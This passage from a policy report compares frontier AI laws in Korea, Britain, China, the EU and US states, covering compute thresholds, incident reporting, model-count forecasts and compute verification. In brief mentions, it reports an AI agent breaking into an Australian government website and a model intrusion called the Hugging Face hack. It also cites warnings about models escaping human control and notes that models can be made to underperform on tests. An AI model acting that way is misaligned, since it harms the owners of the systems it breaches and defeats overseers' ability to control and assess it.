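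In practice, this part of the law is aimed at foreign companies. According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim, a company without an office in Korea must appoint a representative there if, in the previous year, it had at least 1 trillion won in revenue, at least 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of more than a million daily Korean users over the last three months. One of the representative's jobs is to submit the results of the company's safety work.

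### What a covered developer must do and report

A covered developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

The public has no right to see them. Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) notes that this is not strictly a transparency duty towards users. The Act's "transparency" article requires that people be told when they are using AI and that what it generates be labelled, however little compute went into the AI. The public may learn more about severe risks from Korea's AI Safety Institute. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that the institute decided in June 2026 to gradually publish its test results, which it had kept private since it opened in November 2024.

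The science ministry published non-binding guidelines on the safety duties the day the Act took effect. They cover who is responsible, how to assess foreseeable risks and how to keep monitoring them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*. Park finds them broad and ambiguous. A binding notice was still in draft in August 2026. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a lobby group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, criticised the draft that month in its *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026).

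The draft counts all training-related compute, including fine-tuning and the preparation of data, but lets developers exclude compute that did not substantially improve the system. A company that brings someone else's AI within the law through a "substantial modification" takes on the full set of duties. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 1.5 × 10^25:

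9 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25 = 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP

If the other two conditions are met and the change counts as substantial, the second company is responsible for the system throughout its life, and the first has no duties under Article 32. Under the EU's one-third rule, the second company would not become a provider.

BSA objects that the second company can't inspect training data or design decisions it had no part in. The objection is reasonable, and limiting that company's duties to the risks it added would be fairer. But this fine-tuning would cost about $10 million at Jack Clark's 2024 estimate of compute prices, far beyond the routine adaptation BSA is worried about. A company spending that much could test the finished model and ask the original developer for its records. A model so close to the threshold that a small adjustment pushes it over is a harder case. The outcome then depends on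 the word "substantial", which the draft doesn't define.

**Incident reports.** The draft asks for three:

- a first report within 24 hours of learning of the incident
- a report on the initial response within 7 days of the first report
- a final report within 15 days of the first report, covering the cause, the scale of the harm and how the developer will prevent a recurrence

The draft defines an incident as a malfunction or similar cause actually harming someone's life, body or fundamental rights, or seriously harming public safety. BSA points out that fundamental rights in Korea's constitution include privacy, property and free expression, so developers might have to report minor errors. It also warns that developers might assess fewer risks to have fewer incidents to report. Requiring a minimum level of severity would address most of these concerns. But BSA's examples of sufficiently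 severe harm are death, serious injury and major property damage, and a definition that narrow could exclude an intrusion like the Hugging Face hack, as California's does. The draft's wording would arguably include such an intrusion, since breaking into a company's systems can violate property or privacy rights.

### The grace period and the review

The Act's duties already apply, but for at least a year from January 2026 the ministry will generally not investigate companies, order corrections or impose fines under it. It makes exceptions for serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. Officials said they might extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

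The fines will be small even afterwards, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000). California can seek about fifty times as much for one violation. A developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem. For a large company, the order is probably a more serious threat than the fine.

When the ministry published the draft decree in November 2025, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" and industry representatives said it would hurt competitiveness, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. No Korean company meets the conditions for Article 32, so that article is close to non-existent for Korean developers, and it is hard to see how it would hurt their competitiveness much.

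The rule may change before the ministry enforces it. A working group that the ministry launched in March 2026 is expected to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable test, whether the duties should attach to models or to the systems built on them, and who should bear them. BSA, a member of the group, wanted the ministry to delay the binding notice until the group had finished. A delay would save companies from preparing twice, but it would leave the incident deadlines without legal force while the most capable systems are already in use. The ministry also planned to work with about 25 representatives of companies, public bodies and the research community to complete a national AI safety plan in December, according to *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표* (김, 2026).

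### Britain: testing by agreement

Britain's general policy on AI predates the summit and fits poorly with a frontier tier. In a white paper of March 2023, which Park quotes, the government said it would "not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies". Existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, would deal with AI in their own fields. But a frontier law places duties on a technology's developers before anyone knows all its uses, and no existing regulator was responsible for AI outside its own field.

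Britain's Conservative government accepted in February 2024 that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems might eventually need binding rules, but it wanted to understand the risks better first. Labour promised such rules in its election manifesto that year. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out a government's plans for the coming session of Parliament, the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it did not list a bill to do so.

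That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate within a year to make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give its testing institute more independence. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because ministers wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright. The change tied a fairly narrow measure about a few developers to a bitter dispute between AI companies and the creative industries, and Britain still has no binding law on frontier AI.

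Britain does have the AI Security Institute, which the government set up around the time of the summit as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Developers give the institute access to their models by agreement, sometimes before release. Its staff test for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and share their findings with the developer. In late 2024, for example, the institute and its American counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and OpenAI's o1. Developers can also give the institute access that ordinary users don't get. For example, it ran its recent cyber tests of OpenAI's Astra models with the safeguards off.

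The institute is not a regulator, so it can't demand a model, insist on more time, fine a company or delay a release. No British law obliges developers to publish anything about severe risks. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers but few staff. Voluntary access has probably made legislation seem less urgent to British ministers because the leading companies already cooperate, but the law Kyle described would have covered a company that stopped cooperating.

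In September 2026, OpenAI told the government of Australia, another Bletchley signatory, that an AI agent had broken into a government website. The government judged this voluntary disclosure insufficient. In November it announced plans for compulsory independent evaluations, incident reports and a dedicated regulator, according to 김's article that month. It had not yet decided which developers the law would cover or when it would start.

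### China: influence on the public

China regulates AI through a series of targeted rules. Park lists four, which cover recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), synthetic media such as deepfakes (January 2023), generative AI services (August 2023) and labels for AI-generated content (September 2025). None of them imposes heavier duties based on training compute.

The rules on recommendation algorithms sort services by other features, including their capacity to shape public opinion or mobilise people, the kind of content, the number of users, the importance of the data and how far the service influences users' behaviour. A provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" must file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of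 algorithm, where it is used, a self-assessment and information for publication.

The 2023 rules extend this filing duty to generative AI services with the same influence on opinion and also require a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard indicates what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Providers test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and a model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions that the standard says it must not answer. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered with the national regulator, far more than there are frontier models in the world.

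The 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A small public chatbot trained with 10^23 FLOP may therefore need an assessment and a filing, while a company that trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it only for its own research needs neither under these rules. The exemption makes sense if the main danger is what an AI system tells millions of people, but it means the rules do little about a model that escapes its developer's control during testing or speeds up the company's work on a more powerful successor.

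Chinese officials have begun to address such risks more directly. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. These standards could apply during training and internal use, before the filing rules take effect. But the announcement is a plan and does not yet create a tier of frontier developers or give them any duties.

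The clearest statement about frontier models that month was an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that these models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay may indicate what the drafters of a law will be expected to consider, though it has no legal force itself. Before these statements, Park thought China was unlikely to adopt the comprehensive AI law that a group of Chinese scholars had proposed in 2024.

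### How much the Declaration allows

The Declaration let each signatory adapt its policies to "national circumstances", and all three can say they have. Korea requires reports to a minister, Britain arranges tests, and China assesses services that could influence the public. None requires a frontier developer to publish a safety framework, although the signatories had encouraged developers to be transparent.

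The differences would matter in an incident like the Hugging Face hack. If an unreleased model broke into another company's systems, no frontier law would require its developer to tell the British government, and China's filing rules would not apply. Korea's draft notice might require a report within 24 hours, but the Act covers companies that develop and provide AI, so a developer could argue that the law did not cover a model it had never provided to anyone.

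## Which developers each law covers

A developer can have a full set of duties for an AI model in one jurisdiction and none for the same model in another. Four hypothetical developers illustrate this. A and B have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but A has $5 billion in yearly revenue and B has $100 million. C also has $5 billion in yearly revenue but trained its model with only 4 × 10^25 FLOP. D has $50 million in yearly revenue and trained its model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but the model matches the leading ones on a test of cyberattack ability.

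We assume that all four models are general-purpose and have unpublished parameters, and that their developers have no affiliates and sell everywhere. In the table, "publish" means releasing a document about the model, "test" means evaluating it for dangerous abilities, "report" means telling officials about serious incidents, and "audit" means paying an outsider to check compliance. The New York and Illinois columns show the laws as they will apply once in force.

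| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois | June 2026 federal draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $5 billion | Publish, test, report | Publish, test, report | Publish, test, report | Publish, test, report; yearly audit from 2028 | Publish, test, report; audit twice a year |
| B: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $100 million | Publish, test, report | Publish, report | Publish, report | Publish, report | Publish, report |
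| C: 4 × 10^25 FLOP, $5 billion | Publish, test, report | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| D: 5 × 10^24 FLOP, $50 million, strong at cyberattacks | Publish; test and report only if the model has systemic risk | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Developer A has much the same duties everywhere except for the audit. For these four developers, the three columns differ in only one cell, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork. The word "test" covers different duties in the EU and the United States. The AI Act itself requires A to evaluate its model, whereas the US texts require A to run the tests that its own safety framework promises.

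B has the same model as A but none of A's testing duties in the United States. Based on Jack Clark's 2024 estimate of compute prices, B's training run cost about $140 million, more than the company earns in a year, so investors must be funding it. Illinois, like California, requires B to publish only basic facts about the model, which can go in a system card, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The EU has no revenue test, so B has the same duties to the AI Office as A.

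C is a rich company somewhat behind the frontier. Its model's compute is four times the EU's upper threshold but only 40 percent of the American one. The US texts apply the compute test first, so C's revenue makes no difference. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would probably cover C. According to CSIS, it applies to developers that spent over $5 million on compute for a model and over $100 million on compute for all their models in the past 12 months. At Clark's price, C's model cost about $28 million. D's cost about $3.5 million, so the bill would not cover D either.

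### What happens to D

D is the kind of developer that Governor Newsom worried about when he vetoed SB 1047, and only the EU has much power to regulate it. EU law already requires D to provide the lower tier's documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary. Under Article 51, D can move to the higher tier if the Commission designates its model, or if the model meets the legal test of high-impact capabilities directly, despite being below the compute threshold.

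*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for designating ESM3, a protein-generating model trained with even less compute, about 10^24 FLOP. The argument rests partly on the model's unusual inputs and outputs, one of the criteria in Annex XIII. It first has to establish that a protein model is general-purpose, a step that D's model would not need. The difficulty with designating D's model is that the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, and D's equals them on only one test. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads Article 51 as also requiring a finding that the model poses systemic risk as the Act defines it. A model that could attack many companies' networks would probably meet that requirement.

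But the Commission has to hear about D first. D does not have to send anyone its test results unless an authority asks, and it will not notify the Commission if it decides that its model does not meet the legal standard. The Commission would most likely hear about D through an alert from the scientific panel, which would need to have tested the model or read about it.

No US official could move D into a higher tier. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to report promptly to the legislature if smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. Lawmakers dropped this requirement, which CSIS compares to the EU's power of designation. It was much weaker than the EU's power, because the attorney general could only have proposed a remedy and the legislature would still have had to pass a law. The June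 federal draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of models like C's and D's for three years, while imposing no federal duties on either company. The draft would not have covered D even if its next model passed 10^26, because D would also have needed revenue of more than $50 million.

### Agreement on duties, disagreement on coverage

The table fits the main finding of the CSIS comparison, which covers developments up to June 2026. CSIS compared nine texts: the three state laws, SB 1047, the bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal for legislators. It found that under all nine, developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. The texts differ on who has these duties, which models and risks are covered, and how bad a harm must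 be to count.

The nine texts agree, but this is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because only three are binding laws and New York and Illinois copied much of theirs from California. CSIS attributes the rest of the agreement to the small circle of people involved. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code, Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Code and the California Report, and the same few companies commented on everything. The shared duties therefore reflect what this group could agree on. CSIS calls them a minimum common denominator and doubts that they are enough.

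The laws also differ most on outside checks. Lawmakers added a requirement for third-party checks to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The EU's Code requires outside evaluators but allows exceptions, and Illinois requires an auditor.

Every law covers A, but the laws address different harms, so A may have to report an incident under one and not another. Suppose A's chatbot tells a nurse the wrong dose of a drug and one patient dies. If A has signed the EU's Code, it must report the death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. It would not have to report the death in California, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and one death is far below the state's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Illinois and New York use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as California. The EU's Code also covers large-scale manipulation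 and violations of fundamental rights, which none of the state laws mention.

Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and revenue only determines who is a large one. CSIS wrongly says the law covers only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, which would exclude B completely. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) confirms. CSIS incorrectly gives the date as January 2027.

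### How many models are above the thresholds

There is no official count of models above the compute thresholds, because developers rarely publish their training compute and the notifications the Commission receives are confidential until it lists the models. The usual source is Epoch AI, which estimates compute from public information. In mid-2025, it listed 33 models that it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. The 33 came from about a dozen developers, including Mistral AI in France, Aramco in Saudi Arabia, and ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China. Epoch AI estimated that two models were above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

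Epoch AI rates its training compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models, and it gives no figure for eight. For those eight, which include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it inferred the scale mostly from the models' performance and how much hardware their developers had. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

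For its wider database, Epoch AI gives even broader margins. A "confident" figure should be right within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30. If an outsider put C's model at 4 × 10^25 with the "likely" label, the range would be:

4 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP

C could then be in the EU's lower tier, in its upper tier, or in the upper tiers of both the EU and California.

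Later reports conflict with this list. CSIS writes that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. That total of about 18 is far below the 33 counted a year before. A count of all models ever released can't fall, so CSIS was probably looking at a subset, perhaps only models with firmer estimates. The two sources also disagree about GPT-4.5, which the 2025 list puts at 6.4 × 10^25. The Korean law professor Park quotes an Epoch AI figure of 3.8 × 10^26, so Epoch AI seems to have raised its estimate about sixfold, enough to put the model above the US threshold without further training.

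The public record suggests that more than 30 models had been trained with over 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and at least three with over 10^26 by May 2026. Both counts are minimums. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, guesses that a 2026 model, "probably Mythos 5", took 1.3 × 10^27. Although that figure is a guess, it would be surprising if none of the leading models of 2026 had used more compute than xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025.

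### The forecast for 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. Their medians are 165 above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26. They did not extend a line through past counts. They forecast the total amount of compute and then divided it among models:

1. They assumed that all compute used for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower.
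2. They assigned 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the next two years. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.
3. They gave the largest model of each year between 5 and 50 percent of the training compute. In 2023, for example, Gemini Ultra took an estimated 5 × 10^25 of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, or 37 percent.
4. They divided the compute among models of different sizes as in 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 percent.

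They ran this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The third step matters a lot. If the largest model takes half of the compute, at most two developers can train a model that large, but if it takes 5 percent, up to twenty can, and many more models exceed a fixed threshold.

| Models released by the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% range) | Above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% range) |
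| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Each year adds more models than the last. If all 165 forecast models were subject to the EU's upper tier, the AI Office unit that had 36 staff in 2026 would have four to five models per person. But the forecast is not a count of who would have legal duties, because it includes models sold only in China and models that their developers have since withdrawn, and it leaves out companies that take on duties by modifying someone else's model.

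Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within their predicted ranges. But they had drawn several inputs from those same years, so later years are a better test, and the results for those are mixed. The forecast looks good for the 10^25 threshold. There were 33 known models in June 2025. Developers had announced about two a month in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and at that pace the total would have reached 45 by December, the forecast's median.

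The forecast for the 10^26 threshold looks high. Only three models were known to exceed it in May 2026, which is at the very bottom of the forecast's range for the end of 2025, and the median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also looks high. It projected about 30 models by the start of 2027, and about 10 even in its conservative scenario, in which investment stalls. The two forecasts use the same database, so their agreement adds little evidence for either.

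One reason may be that developers stopped scaling up their models as quickly. Each new GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that OpenAI broke the trend with GPT-5 after GPT-4.5, a very large model, had disappointed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found fewer notable new models in 2025 than in 2024 in every major region, though the latest year always looks low at first because researchers keep adding older models to the database.

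The other reason for the gap is secrecy about training compute, and it is impossible to say how much of the gap this explains. If most of the leading models of 2026 were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the true count could already be within the forecast range. A regulator could settle this if developers had to report each model's training compute, but California and Illinois do not require that, and New York's disclosure statement covers owners and contacts instead.

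### Thresholds that move with the largest model

A fixed threshold will cover more and more models as long as training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning also examine an alternative, in which the threshold is a fraction of the largest training run so far. Every three months, for instance, a regulator could look up the largest existing model and apply the rules to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. With Grok 4 as the largest:

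5 × 10^26 ÷ 10 = 5 × 10^25 FLOP

A and B would be covered and D would not. C would just miss the threshold, at 4 × 10^25.

Such a rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. A stricter rule, covering models within about a factor of 3 of the largest, would cover 6 to 8 a year, and a looser one, within about a factor of 30, would cover 20 to 24. These numbers are uncertain too, with a 90 percent range of 7 to 35 for a factor of ten in 2028. Still, a regulator could plan its staffing around them far more easily than around a total that might be 103 or 306.

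Developers would lose some predictability, because the threshold would depend on what their competitors do. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. If the largest run grew at that rate, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 in a year, and a new model identical to A's would no longer be covered. A company planning a long training run could not be sure whether it would have any duties when it released the model. Under California's law, the officials who review its definitions should favour tests that a developer can apply before training begins, which is harder with a moving threshold.

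However, the threshold can only rise, because it depends on the largest training run to date. A developer that plans to stay below today's threshold can therefore rely on having no duties. The only uncertainty is for developers above it, whose duties may end if the threshold rises. A regulator could remove most of that uncertainty by applying the threshold in force when training starts.

Finding out the size of the largest run is harder. If the largest run is Grok 4's, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the guess about Mythos 5 is right, the threshold is 1.3 × 10^26, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is no longer covered. If a regulator relied on public estimates, a correction to the largest model's figure as big as the one to GPT-4.5 would raise or lower the threshold about sixfold. The regulator would need confidential figures from every leading developer, including for unreleased models,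 and would have to publish the resulting threshold so that everyone else could apply it.

A rule could also cover a fixed number of models. Epoch AI currently calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute at release, but in September 2025 it used the top ten. A cap would suit a small regulator, but developers would have to know their models' ranks. A company whose model would have ranked fifth could also avoid the duties because a competitor released a slightly larger model a week earlier.

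Any relative threshold also releases later models from duties merely because someone else has trained a bigger one. Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier. D's model, trained with a hundredth of Grok 4's compute, would fall outside every relative threshold they consider.

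## How well training compute stands in for capability

Compute thresholds are aimed at the wrong developers if many models are like D's, which is strong at cyberattacks but was trained with little compute. If such models are rare, a law can reasonably start with compute and deal with the exceptions separately. How common they are depends on how closely compute tracks what a model can do. A threshold also needs a figure that developers can calculate and regulators can check.

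### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for compute thresholds in 2024, and their argument has three steps. First, more training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so regularly that researchers speak of "scaling laws". Second, models with a lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. Third, more capable models tend to be more dangerous, because people can misuse them for more things and rely on them more heavily.

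None of these links is tight. Models got worse at a few tasks as they grew, and some abilities seemed to appear suddenly. The danger also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. To see how the looseness adds up, suppose that each link has a correlation of 0.8 and that nothing else connects compute with risk. In a simple linear model, the overall correlation is:

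0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

The practical advantages matter just as much to their argument:

- Developers can estimate compute before training, so they can protect a model from theft while they are still training it.
- Cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.
- Compute is hard to fake. A developer can make a model do badly on a test without making it less able, but using less compute normally produces a weaker model.
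- Compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler put the cost at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

The last advantage shrinks over time. The computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years, and at that rate the $70 million run would cost about $19 million four years later.

Timing is the hardest of these advantages to replace. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that regulating by capability would be more direct. But developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even release, and by then someone may have stolen it.

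Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should mainly trigger scrutiny, meaning notification, tests and risk assessments, and that the results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. They say a law can require a few precautions of every developer above the threshold, but developers should be able to drop any that prove unnecessary. In general, cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and more provisional duties. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks the concentration of a contaminant before deciding whether to do a full risk assessment.

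By that standard, a compute threshold suits California's transparency and incident reports well, but is less suited to the yearly audits that SB 1047 would have required for every covered model. Newsom's objection to regulating by size was stronger against duties like those audits than against using size as a first filter.

### Measuring compute from the chips

The hardware method, the alternative to the 6-times rule, multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their running time and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. Take 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. The developer runs them at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

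50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

This training run passes the EU's threshold on the sixth day and the American one on the 58th. But its total compute depends heavily on utilisation, which is typically between 20 and 60 percent for language models, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). At 20 percent, the total is only 7.8 × 10^25, and the run stays below the American threshold if utilisation is under about 26 percent. The total also depends on the chips' peak speed, which is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an official who takes the wrong figure from the data sheet will be off by a factor of about two.

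Erben and colleagues, who wrote their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that the regulator use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. Suppose the hardware method gives 1.2 × 10^26 and the 6-times rule gives 8.5 × 10^25:

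√(1.2 × 10^26 × 8.5 × 10^25) ≈ 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP

Two calculations made in good faith put this model on opposite sides of the US threshold, and their average is just above it. An error of this size matters only to developers close to a threshold, and it is small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds.

### What to count

The choice of what to include can change the compute total much more than the method used to calculate it. In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Their reasons were that scaling laws describe this stage and that later fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total.

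That argument was soon out of date. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on later training, mainly to improve its reasoning. The 2025 study, which Heim also co-wrote, recommends counting all computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters, unless there is a clear reason to leave it out. It also includes computation that produces training material tailored to the model's current state.

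Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it, especially in reinforcement learning. In the study's example, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. Language models that learn by trial and error also have to generate their attempts, so a law that counts reinforcement learning, as California's does, should say whether it counts the compute used to generate them.

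Sources disagree on when training compute should include the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from. Erben and colleagues would leave it out if other developers could reuse the data, just as nobody counts the effort of writing the books a model trains on. The Commission, following the preamble to the AI Act, counts it unless the data is publicly accessible.

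Counting it raises further questions. A developer may generate ten answers and keep only the best. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so if both models are the same size and the answers equally long:

10 × 2 = 20 operations per parameter to generate the answers

1 × 6 = 6 operations per parameter to train on the one it keeps

If the regulator counts only the answer the developer kept, the count for generation is 2 operations per parameter instead of 20. If another company's model generated the data, the developer may not know how much compute that took. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition will give developers a reason to favour methods that fall outside it.

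### Who could check the figure

The EU, the United States and Britain all rely on self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to verify them, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. He and Erben and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that could help:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Main weakness | When available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
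| Both compute estimates, compared with energy use | Mistakes and inconsistent figures | A careful liar can make the figures agree | Now |
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Misses companies with their own data centres; incomplete if a customer uses several providers | Now |
| Software that recognises AI training | Whether the chips were training a model | 95 percent accurate in tests, but not systematically tested against disguised training | Now, if providers cooperate |
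| Power monitoring | Large computing sites, including undeclared ones | Cannot by itself tell AI training from, say, climate simulation | Now, for rough detection |
| Meters built into chips | The number of operations performed | No working prototypes | After about 5.5 to 8 years |

The last estimate is 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Cloud records are much more practical, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the AI Office would often need help from other governments. Some developers are also part of the same company as their cloud provider, or work closely with it, which makes the provider an unreliable source.

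A regulator could also look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. Officials would then know where to ask questions, but they couldn't tell from this alone whether a developer was dishonest or unusually efficient.

These checks should expose a large lie. The developer of the 50,000-chip run would have to hide more than a third of the run's compute to report a figure below 10^26, and electricity records or an employee could reveal that. The checks would not catch a developer who underreports by 5 percent. This is tolerable for a first filter, since a model 5 percent below a threshold is hardly safer than one just above it.

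### Hooker's critique

Accurate compute figures are of little use if compute is a poor indicator of capability. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, she led the research lab at Cohere, a model developer that made the same case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Cohere has a commercial interest in how governments set thresholds, but the evidence can be judged on its merits.

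Hooker's main evidence is that small models now often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Cohere's Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 percent in about two years. Hooker credits better data, better training methods and new model designs.

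These examples are weaker evidence against compute as a proxy for capability than they seem, because they compare models by parameter count. By the 6-times rule, a model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute to train as one with 180 billion if it learns from 22.5 times as many tokens. The small models were also newer. The comparisons show that developers learned to do more with fewer parameters, but they don't show that a developer using the best current methods gains little from more compute.

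Hooker's other objections are harder to dismiss:

- If two models used the same compute but only one had safety training, a compute threshold treats them alike.
- Some fields need less compute than others. Models for biology and computer code tend to need little, while a multilingual model needs more for each language it adds.
- Nobody has shown that danger rises sharply at any particular threshold. One biology model passed the 10^23 threshold in Biden's executive order sixfold without appearing to pose a clearly different risk from earlier ones.
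- Researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale.

Hooker has since criticized scaling again in *On the slow death of scaling*, an essay that Dubach (2026) discusses in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this but think Hooker misunderstands what thresholds are for. If a threshold only determines which models are examined, the examination will show which of two equally large models is safer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that a crude measure does little harm when it triggers a duty to register or report. Some companies will have to do more paperwork than the legislature intended, but the government will learn much more about which companies are building which models. Banning a model because of its training compute would require far better evidence.

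Using training compute as a first filter, with closer examination to follow, works for harmless models above the threshold but not for dangerous ones below it. A dangerous model that the filter misses is never examined, so nobody corrects the mistake. Erben and colleagues reply that the European Commission can designate such models individually, but that does not help in the US states.

### Efficiency gains

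How often the filter misses a dangerous model depends partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 90 percent range of 2 to 22 months.

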